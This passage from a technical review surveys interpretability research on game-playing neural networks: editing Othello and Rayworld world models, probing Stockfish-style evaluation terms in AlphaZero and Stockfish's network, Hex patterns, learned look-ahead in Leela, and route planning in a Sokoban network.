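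| World | Probe, trained network | Probe, untrained network | Smallest change | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.976 | 0.583 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.970 | 0.700 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flips | 0.990 | 0.588 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
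| Two discs, 128 rays | 0.973 | 0.945 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Two discs, 8 rays | 0.932 | 0.919 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

### Simpler rules, less editable boards

All three edits succeed in standard Othello. With standard placement and no flips, they all fail, although the probe reads the board perfectly. They fail because every game without flips fills in the same checkerboard, though in a different order. The four starting discs form a checkerboard, with colours alternating along rows and columns. A new black disc has to trap a white one against another black disc, so it lands two squares from that disc, where a checkerboard would also have black. Since discs never flip, the pattern never breaks.

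The colour of a disc therefore follows from its square, and the network can predict every legal move from a list of occupied squares. The perfect probe score is not evidence of what the network learned, since a probe on an untrained network gets the same score. The failed edits don't really show a fault in the network either, because they put a black disc on a white disc's square, which never happens in the training games. A programmer writing code for this game could also leave out the colours.

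With adjacent placement and no flips, the failure is more puzzling because legal moves do depend on colour. The trained network's probe scores far higher than the untrained control's, but this comparison is misleading. A disc's colour never changes after someone places it, and a linear probe on the list of moves itself scores 0.988, about as well as any probe on the network. The trained network's high score may reflect only a record of who played where.

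The inverse map did work in this game when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it only to positions after 20 moves, with an Edit Index of +0.86. The same map also worked after 18 or 22 moves but failed after 19 or 21, when the other player is to move. Colour therefore does affect the network's predictions, but apparently not through a single representation used on every turn, whereas an engine uses the same stored board throughout.

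Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that editing can work even with adjacent placement. One of their Othello variants uses this placement rule and removes trapped discs from the board. In a network trained on both this variant and standard Othello, edits to the variant's boards worked almost as well with probes for the standard game as with the variant's own probes. This may be because standard Othello forces the network to represent the full board, and it can then use that representation for both games. Chawla and colleagues scored their edits differently, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable.

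In standard Othello, the layers where edits work also fit with a stored game state. The inverse map succeeds only after the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks of layers. When Brodjian and colleagues stopped the last two blocks from reading earlier moves, the network's predictions hardly got worse. Stopping the last four did more damage. The network seems to assemble a board by about the middle block and then work out the legal moves from it, in the same order as an engine. But it could still use many local rules to assemble the board.

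### Two discs seen through rays

The other world, Rayworld, is closer to a physics engine. Two discs move at constant velocity across a flat area, and an observer sees them along a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither, so a frame is a row of 128 numbers. The observer never receives distances directly, but a disc covers more rays when it is nearer. A disc straight ahead covers about 32 rays at a distance of 4 and about 16 at a distance of 8.

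The simulator's state is eight numbers, a position and a velocity in two dimensions for each disc. The network receives the frames and has to predict the next one. Brodjian and colleagues made each edit by moving one disc to a random free place and leaving its velocity unchanged. They rejected any sequence in which the discs would touch each other or a wall, so the experiment can't reveal any shortcut for handling collisions.

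Both probe-based edits failed in the 128-ray world, but the inverse map succeeded. After the smallest change at full strength, the linear probe decoded the disc at its new position, but the predicted frame hardly changed.

The edits may have failed because the probe was reading positions that training did nothing to represent. The nonlinear probe scored 0.945 on the untrained network, almost as high as its 0.973 on the trained one. But Brodjian and colleagues also built a version in which each disc is brightest at its centre and fades towards the edge. There, training raised the linear probe's score from 0.62 to 0.96, and both probe-based edits still failed, at −0.09 and −0.19. This is better evidence that training can make a quantity easier to decode without making it editable through the probe that reads it.

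The network might instead hold several copies of each position, as Joseph and colleagues' video encoders might for direction of motion. Only the inverse map would then be sure to overwrite every copy. Brodjian and colleagues have some evidence against multiple copies in Rayworld. They measured the average shift across all the activations when a disc's position changes, then moved the activations in that direction. This should change every linear copy at once, but the Edit Index reached only −0.02. All these edits could still have missed a nonlinear code for position.

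### Moving pictures instead of objects

Brodjian and colleagues hypothesize that the network's early layers shift the recent frames to where the discs should appear next, and its later layers refine the result. They suggest that the network has no two-dimensional map of the discs. When they passed each layer's activations straight to the output, they found a rough version of the next frame after the third block and most of the final version after the fifth. The inverse map's edits also improve over these layers.

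In that case, the inverse map succeeds because it has learned to write a partly drawn picture into the network. Its success shows that a simulator can control the network, but not that the network stores what the simulator stores.

Two further experiments fit this account and indicate that the network is easiest to edit in terms of what the observer sees. Brodjian and colleagues first left the activations alone and replaced the most recent input frames with frames from the edited world. Replacing one frame gave an Edit Index of −0.09, two gave +0.36 and three gave +0.63, about the same as the inverse map. They then described each disc in the 8-ray world by which rays it covers instead of by its coordinates, which raised the Edit Index for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.59. Dividing the area into an even grid with the same number of cells raised it only to +0.35.

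Brodjian and colleagues' hypothesis resembles reprojection, a shortcut in real-time graphics, though they don't make the comparison themselves. A virtual reality headset has to show a new image many times a second. When the graphics processor is too slow to draw one, the headset's software instead shifts one or more finished frames to match the latest movement of the wearer's head. The headset gets this movement from its sensors, whereas the Rayworld network would have to infer the discs' movement from earlier frames. Reprojection is also a stopgap in a system that still has the full scene, while the network may have only the pictures.

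This shortcut comes from an engine's rendering code, so a catalogue that covers only physics and game-playing would miss it. It also suggests checking for errors when hidden objects come into view, because an old frame contains no pixels for anything that was hidden when the engine drew it. In one version of Rayworld, discs vanish for up to 12 frames at a time, and the network still predicts almost as well as possible. It therefore cannot be shifting only the latest frame, though it might use frames from before the disc vanished.

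Edits in Rayworld also don't last as they would in an engine. In one test, the inverse map successfully moved a disc in the next frame, with an index of +0.61, but one frame later the index dropped to −0.63. The network had gone back to relying on the original input frames, which all showed the disc on its old path. Brodjian and colleagues could make the change last only by using the inverse map to rewrite the earlier frames too, starting from the second.

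### The least a predictor must remember

Brodjian and colleagues use causal states to explain why some worlds lead to an editable state. The concept comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what it takes to predict a process. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that can happen later, so the causal state is the least that a perfect predictor has to remember.

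Suppose a machine counts seconds, and a lamp flashes whenever the count is divisible by 3. The machine's state is the count, which grows without limit, but the remainder after dividing by 3 is enough to predict the flashes. At a count of either 4 or 7, the next flash is two seconds away, and another follows every three seconds. The process therefore has three causal states, one for each remainder, and a predictor that keeps only the remainder can't represent a change from 4 to 7.

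In Othello without flips and with standard placement, the occupied squares and the player to move are enough to predict the rest of the game, so the causal state leaves out colour. Brodjian and colleagues propose that a network takes a shortcut when it drops distinctions that the simulator makes but prediction doesn't need. Unlike the approximations in the catalogue, such a shortcut causes no errors unless somebody edits the state or changes the rules the network was trained on.

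A network trained on standard Othello can discard less information about the board, although Nanda and colleagues' results suggest that the full board matters less towards the end of the game. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the full board right, and this becomes more common as the board fills up. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves.

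A real network can also fail to reach the causal state. Cao and colleagues describe a test that Vafa and others ran on a network trained on championship games. Given two openings that lead to the same board, the network treated a move as legal after one and illegal after the other. A perfect predictor of legal moves would make the same predictions after both.

The theory also suggests how to make a network retain more information. Suppose the counting machine has a switch that makes the lamp flash on even counts instead, and someone may press it at any time. Counts of 4 and 7 now have different possible futures, so the predictor has to remember the remainder after dividing by 6. Because the predictor can't foresee when the switch will be pressed, the number of causal states rises from three to six.

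In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues made the observer's viewpoint the input that the network could not predict. Each frame came from a different viewpoint, and the network received the next viewpoint only after it had processed the current frame. To draw the next frame, it could use only the activations it had computed before it knew that viewpoint. The discs' positions would help it draw the frame from any angle, whereas a half-finished picture from one angle would be of little use. Game engines keep a scene's state separate from its picture for much the same reason, so that they can draw the scene from wherever the player moves the camera.

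With 8 rays, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for the smallest-change edit and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering, so both counted as successes. With 128 rays, they improved only to +0.20 and +0.14. When the network could still access all the earlier frames after learning the viewpoint, the gain disappeared, and the 8-ray scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61. Brodjian and colleagues had predicted this, because such a network never has to summarize the frames before learning the viewpoint.

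The causal state determines which distinctions a network has to keep, but not the form in which it keeps them. For example, a few recent frames can contain the same information as a set of coordinates. In another version of Rayworld, five fixed observers watched the discs from all sides, so different positions nearly always produced different frames. The causal state should then be close to the simulator's state, and a linear probe read it with an R² of 0.98. The probe-based edits still failed, with scores of +0.02 and −0.10.

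Brodjian and colleagues reply that the network never had to prepare for an unknown viewpoint in that version. But this is evidence about how the network stores information more than how much it stores. The successful training method also changed two things at once, hiding the next viewpoint and forcing everything through a single set of activations. Training a network with a single set of activations but a fixed viewpoint would show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

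## Hand-written evaluation terms in chess and Hex networks

A network that predicts legal moves in Othello has to work out what is on the board. Most chess networks receive the board as input, so finding representations of the pieces inside them proves little. Evaluation terms are a harder test because the rules of chess don't define a safe king or set its worth in pawns. Engineers developed formulas for these terms through experience and many test games. A network that computed the same formulas without ever encountering them would have independently arrived at the engineers' judgement as well as the facts of the game.

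### How the hand-written score is built

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists the thirteen terms that Stockfish 14.1 adds together in its hand-written evaluation. Material is the value of the pieces, adjusted for where they stand. Imbalance is a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, above all a pair of bishops. Mobility counts the safe squares each piece can move to, and space counts the secure squares in the centre. King safety covers the pawns that shelter the king, the weak squares nearby and the enemy pieces that could attack it. Threats covers attacks on the opponent's weak points. Passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on the way to the far side, earn a bonus because they may become queens. A term called "winnable" lowers the score in endings that are hard to win. The other five terms score how well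 the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens are placed.

A passed pawn matters more when few pieces are left to stop it. Stockfish therefore gave each term a middlegame value m and an endgame value e, and blended them as pm + (1 − p)e, where p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on b1 and pawns on b6, f2 and g2, while Black has a king on g8, a rook on b8 and pawns on e6, f7, g7 and h7. With simple piece values, White has 8 points and Black has 9, so material gives −1. White's rook can move safely to nine squares and Black's to six, because White would recapture if Black's rook took the pawn on b6. At a tenth of a pawn per square (an invented weight, like the others here), mobility adds 0.3. A passed pawn two squares from promotion is worth 0.4 in the middlegame and 1.2 in the endgame. If p is 0.25, White's pawn on b6 adds 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75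 × 1.2 = 1. The total is +0.3, which slightly favors White despite Black's extra pawn.

### Stockfish's terms inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing itself. It convincingly beat Stockfish 8, which Klein attributes partly to its finding long-term advantages that Stockfish missed. Its network receives the current position, the seven before it and a few details such as castling rights. It outputs a probability for each move and a value, its estimate of the game's result. Neither the training data nor the design contained Stockfish's evaluation terms, so any match between those terms and what the network learned would be convergence.

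McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues carried out the first large search for such matches in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; published in PNAS in 2022). They took 93 quantities from Stockfish 8, counting each side and phase of the game separately, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

The researchers trained a linear probe for every quantity, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million training steps. Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit accidental patterns, so the researchers penalised the probe's weights to force it to rely on a small share of them. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

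As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw input and on random target numbers. Early copies of the network, which had learned little or nothing, were a further control, and probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score from them. The R² for that score began to climb after about 16,000 steps and exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards by step 64,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

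Probes also accurately detected whether the player is in check, can take the enemy queen or faces mate in one move. Accuracy on mate threats rose all the way through the network, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign of at least one move of look-ahead. Probes did worst on pawn structure. Many of the quantities with low scores involved pawns, and a few stayed near zero throughout training.

A low score doesn't show that the network lacks a concept. Stockfish's threats term, which the probes predict rather poorly, adds up many kinds of threat using values its programmers chose. A network could represent all of these threats but assign them different values. The penalty on the probe's weights also lowers the score for concepts spread over many squares. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network with a separate signal on each square for "the queen can be captured here". A sparse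 probe would keep the signals for the most common squares and miss the rest.

The same penalty makes the result for material more convincing. An unrestricted linear probe could calculate the difference in material from the input, because it is a plain sum over the board. The sparse probe couldn't until training had gathered the information into a few activations. The trained network therefore seems to hold a compact record of who is ahead in material, as a hand-written engine does.

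### The order in which terms matter

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value from the hand-written terms. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is a term, each w is its weight and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When they used only piece counts, the fitted piece values settled close to the traditional ones after about 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader terms, material began to count at 16,000 steps, and king safety, mobility and threats from 32,000. Space came late and counted for little.

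Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached a similar order by looking at random samples of 100 games between earlier and later copies of the network, before seeing the other results. He found that the network improved mainly at judging material between steps 16,000 and 32,000, and mainly at king safety between steps 32,000 and 64,000.

The piece values are weaker evidence of a shared method than they seem. If a rook helps a player win more than a bishop does, any accurate predictor of results will give the rook a higher fitted value, however the predictor works internally.

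### Queens about to be captured

The probes' largest errors were more revealing. McGrath and colleagues took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 and looked at the 0.05% of test positions where its error was largest. In twelve of these positions the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. They found this pattern in the first combination of term, layer and training stage they tried.

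If Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's in return, the hand-written formula counts White about nine points down. Stockfish doesn't use that number because its quiescence search plays out the captures first. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to account for the pending capture. The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score, but its predictions also accounted for the pending capture.

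Neural networks and hand-built engines divide the work differently between search and evaluation. Someone who looks in a network only for the terms of a hand-written evaluation function will therefore miss computations in it that do what engineers assigned to the search in a hand-built engine.

### The network that replaced the formula

Stockfish allows a direct comparison because several versions contained both a hand-written formula and a network. Pálsson and Björnsson calculated both scores for 100,000 positions, then used Shapley values to estimate how much each hand-written term contributes to each score. A term's Shapley value is the increase in explained variation from adding that term, averaged over all possible orders of adding the terms.

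| Term | Hand-written score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Five piece-placement terms together | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The hand-written column adds up to 1 because that score is the sum of the terms. The network's column adds up to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's score. By either figure, a weighted sum of these terms misses a good deal of what the network computes.

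King safety drops from third place to sixth. The network judges attacks well, so Pálsson and Björnsson suggest that it has found a better way to assess them, not that it ignores the king. In the positions they examined where the two scores clearly favoured opposite sides, the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. The network was also better at recognising forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote.

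One study trained probes on a chess network's input and on its first hidden layer. The probes predicted every term better from the hidden layer. The gain was more than fourfold for the "winnable" term and close to nothing for space, and the probes generally matched king safety and threats poorly. The study did not test an untrained layer, which might also have improved the results by giving the probes fewer numbers to work with.

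### What Stockfish's network learned from

This network would likely agree with the formula if it had learned from the formula's scores, as it had at first. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, from August 2020, explains that the developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. An earlier version of Stockfish supplied such evaluations, using its hand-written terms.

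The training target was therefore the formula's score after a search, which can differ greatly from its score for the position on the board. If the formula rates a position as level but the search finds a fork that wins a rook, the target is a large advantage. A network can learn to output that value without searching. Pálsson and Björnsson were impressed that the network detected forks without looking ahead, but such targets already included the results of a search.

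By version 14.1, the version studied, Stockfish's training data came from both Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. According to Stockfish's developers, the training set for version 14 combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Leela had learned through self-play, but the Stockfish evaluations may carry traces of Stockfish's hand-written formula, even if a newer network produced them, because the first networks had imitated it.

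Agreement here is therefore poor evidence of convergence. The disagreement about king safety is more informative, because the network diverged from a formula that shaped its predecessors' training.

### How the formula disappeared

Stockfish 11 was the last release without a network. In the developers' first test in 2020, the version with a network won 24,193 of 60,000 games against the hand-written version and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo rating points. Later, in August, the developers combined the two evaluations. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly even and the faster hand-written formula when it was not.

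An evaluation of +1 had meant an advantage of one pawn, but in version 15.1 Stockfish's developers tied it to the likelihood of winning. They removed the hand-written formula from the development version in the summer of 2023. Soszynski's forum post *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* dates the removal to 11 July, while the project's wiki, quoted in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow* on the chess site Lichess, dates it to August. The wiki also puts the formula about 250 Elo points behind the network, a gap at which the stronger side would take roughly four fifths of the points. Version 16.1 was the first full release without any hand-written evaluation.

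Stockfish 18, released in 2026, brought back one ingredient of the hand-written evaluation by adding "Threat Inputs", which encode which pieces are under attack. Stockfish's announcement reports that they make evaluations more accurate. Engineers no longer decide how much a threat is worth, but they do supply the threats as inputs, so a probe that found threats in this network would partly be finding what its designers put in. The network's training can now draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, so Stockfish's old formula probably has little influence on the training targets.

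### Patterns in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on six-sided cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. Pieces are never captured. Hand-built Hex programs search fewer moves by recognising patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the program can treat the pieces as already connected.

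In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues looked for the bridge and eight other patterns in a program trained with AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern and trained probes to detect it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which keeps the information but scatters the pattern. They then trained the probes again and counted only accuracy above this control.

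Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use what they had found with probes, which the chess studies did not do. For each connecting pattern, they built 100 positions in which the opponent threatens to break the connection and only the right reply wins the game. By the end of training, the program passed these tests for every connecting pattern.

The Hex system passed the tests of its play before the probes could detect the patterns in its network. About halfway through training, the moves selected by the search began to improve, followed by the network's own preferred moves and later by probe accuracy. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a pattern first and the network then learns it, because training pushes the network to predict the moves the search chose. The early Stockfish networks learned in a similar way from the results of a search. In both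 cases, the network learns to give immediately an answer that previously took many steps. Engineers wrote a rule about bridges in Hex to avoid the same kind of work.

The timing is less certain than the general mechanism. Lovering and colleagues counted a 5% rise over the baseline as the start of improvement, both in passing the tests and in probe accuracy. A 5% rise may not represent the same amount of knowledge on both measures. The right moves also began to score unusually high before the program reliably chose them, so some useful information may have been present earlier in a form the probes missed.

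The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. A programmer has good reason to exclude dead cells, since searching them takes time. But the network's training rewarded winning, and a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided.

### Would any strong player contain these terms?

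King safety and material help decide who wins, so a sceptic could argue that a probe will find them in any strong player, however that player chooses its moves. Suppose a probe recovers only the network's estimate of who is winning. If that estimate has a correlation of ρ with a hand-written term, the probe will explain a share ρ² of the term's variation. A correlation of 0.87 would give an R² of 0.75, roughly the result for Stockfish's total score in AlphaZero. Such a correlation would be unremarkable, because Stockfish's score is itself an estimate of who is winning.

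The argument is weaker for narrower quantities, such as whether the opponent threatens mate in one, because an overall estimate of the result would reveal them only partly. It also doesn't explain why, in well-trained copies of AlphaZero's network, probes could read threats, imbalance and the difference in material best in an early layer and much less well in later ones. If the probes were only picking up the final estimate, they should read these terms better as that estimate takes shape. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the terms are intermediate results, which later layers use and then discard or store in a more complicated form.

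A better control than the random targets in the AlphaZero study would be an invented formula that predicts winning as well as Stockfish's king-safety term but combines different features of the position. If probes recovered both equally well, their success with the real term would not be evidence that the network had learned the engineers' formula. Random targets cannot provide this test because they are unrelated to winning.

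The probes of AlphaZero and Stockfish's network do not show that either network uses an evaluation term. Lovering and colleagues tested behaviour but left to future work whether damaging the record of a pattern would spoil the matching move. In the experiments with moving discs, too, networks often held the discs' positions in a form that a probe could read but not edit.

McGrath and colleagues explain that interventions are awkward in chess because changing one feature of a position can change others. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen away removes the threat to capture it but also puts the king in check. An experimenter can instead change the network's activations directly, but this may produce a combination that the network has never processed and cannot handle sensibly.

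### Interventions on Leela

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, made such changes in a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained substitutes for the parts of each layer. Each substitute reproduces the original part's output with only a few units, called features, active at a time. They then worked out what each feature responds to, rather than starting from a list of terms, and checked many of these interpretations against written rules.

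One feature was active on exactly the squares with an enemy knight. Others marked the squares that a bishop can reach or that an enemy rook defends along its row. Two more were active when the network's estimate of the result was very high or very low. Descriptions of complex tactics were less exact. One feature seemed to mark threats of mate by the enemy queen, but that description was correct for only 67% of its activations, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases the description covers.

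In the main case study, White can mate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 cannot reach h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. The network assigned a probability of 28.8% to the mating move and 35.8% to a pawn capture.

Lin and colleagues copied the feature for "defended by the enemy rook" from g7 to h7. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated the rook as defending the pawn. They also deleted the feature that marked White's own pawn on g2, which raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the actual pawn from the board had a similar effect, raising it to 91.7%, so the edit probably did not simply damage the network.

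A third test was less clear. Three features carried information from the bishop's square to h7, and blocking that information lowered the probability of mate only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. But subtracting the contribution once is enough to remove it, and subtracting it again pushes the activations in the opposite direction, so part of the drop may come from disrupting the network rather than from removing the features.

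These interventions show that the network uses some of the ingredients of a hand-written evaluation, at least in the position studied most closely. A hand-built engine also works out which squares each piece attacks or defends, to calculate mobility, threats and king safety. In AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues found a pattern of activations that seems to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square. But the tests on Leela measured effects on its choice of move, not on its estimate of the result. No one has tested whether any network combines such ingredients into something like Stockfish's terms and bases its value on their total.

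### Features that no engineer listed

Starting the analysis from a network's features can also reveal quantities that no engineer wrote down. One feature in Leela is active only on squares of the same colour as the player's king, which doesn't match any of Stockfish's thirteen terms. It is active on fewer than 9% of those squares, so it presumably represents something narrower than this description. Lin and colleagues could not interpret some other features. They also cite work by Schut and others on concepts particular to AlphaZero that human players could learn.

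*Chessformer* (2026) applies a similar method to the chess network Maia-3 and produces 8,192 features, many of which match forks, pins and other tactics on particular squares. Maia networks learn to predict human moves, so a fork feature in Maia-3 may come from the habits of human players. Human games cannot explain a fork feature in Leela, which learned from self-play.

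## Look-ahead search inside chess and Sokoban networks

A hand-written evaluation function scores a position as it stands, so a chess engine relies on search to examine what could happen next. Some chess networks choose a move in a single pass through their layers, without a search program. A program using one of Leela's networks this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Researchers have therefore looked for something like a search inside the layers.

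### Alpha-beta search on a small tree

Suppose an engine can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function would score the four final positions, from the engine's side, as +3 and +1 after A, and as −2 and +6 after B. The engine works through them in order:

1. It scores both positions after A. The opponent would choose the reply that leaves +1, so A is worth +1. The engine stores this number, called alpha, as the score it can already guarantee.
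2. It scores the first position after B and gets −2. The opponent can therefore hold the engine to −2 or less after B. This upper limit is called beta.
3. Beta is below alpha, so B can't turn out better than A. The engine plays A and never examines the fourth position.

The fourth position's score makes no difference. If it were +6, the opponent would avoid that position, and if it were −9, B would only be worse. But the engine can skip the position only because of the order in which it searches. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four positions. Engines therefore try captures and other promising moves first, and many search the later moves less deeply.

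A network could resemble this procedure in only some respects. It might compare branches, back up values from later positions to the first move, prune lines that cannot matter, or search some lines more deeply than others.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can change one square's activations and leave the rest alone.

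The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before it outputs the knight move.

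To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the small network's output hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered position. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

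The information seems to travel from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Part of it passes through one attention head in layer 12 (L12H12), which has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. Jenner and colleagues set only the link between those two squares to zero (h4 to g6 in the example). In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Removing the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

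Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the follow-up was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination square, but left the link to its starting square intact. In 60% of the puzzles in this test, the effect was again at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently computes what the rook would do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

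Finally, a probe that received the first move's destination predicted the follow-up move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The results cover only difficult puzzles that Leela solves. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent immediately captures the piece that just moved, and the effects were generally weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they found look-ahead but did not test whether the network searches through alternatives.

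### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. Patching the destination square of the player's third move, which is the fifth ply, affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. For the seventh ply, a probe still did better than on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low.

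L12H12 also carried information back from these later moves. Its importance depended on which moves in the line landed on the same square. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

Cruz also studied positions in which Leela gave two moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often made Leela more likely to choose the other, so both lines affect the choice.

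### Solutions that the last layers discard

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela fails. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some of those failures in the same network. They passed each layer's activations straight to the output to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles that met otherwise similar criteria, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not.

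The look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten puzzles". Patching the follow-up's square and cutting the link in L12H12 gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. These failures therefore differ from an engine's horizon errors, in which the engine misses a threat beyond its search limit. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's hand-written terms for king safety and threats to measure which moves each layer preferred, and their results suggest that the last layers shift towards safer moves. They then steered the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than would be expected from steering in random directions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had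 previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

The steering is weaker evidence about look-ahead than the recovery rate suggests. The correct move in most of the forgotten puzzles begins a sacrifice, so steering towards aggressive play should help whether or not the network had calculated the line. In the general set, steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Still, the forgotten puzzles show that the result of looking ahead is one of several influences on Leela's choice of move, whereas an alpha-beta engine plays the move with the best backed-up score.

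### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games that learns from rewards alone. It has no search program and no simulator of the game. Its three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over to the next move.

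In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read which way the network would later push a box off each square. These directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and some changed when they ran into a wall.

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and marked the start of the long one. Doing this at the last layer made the network push the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random directions.

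Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The network builds a route as follows:

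1. Small filters detect boxes and targets and raise the numbers on nearby squares.
2. Other filters extend the route a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the extension.
4. The extension filters also carry negative numbers back along a route that has hit an obstacle. This erases part of the route and allows another to form.
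5. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

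The network also has separate channels for moves it will make much later, so the planned routes of two boxes can cross the same square at different times. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold routes caused a 57.6% drop in the solve rate, compared with a 10.5% drop from erasing those in the other 37. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained.

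### Extra time to think

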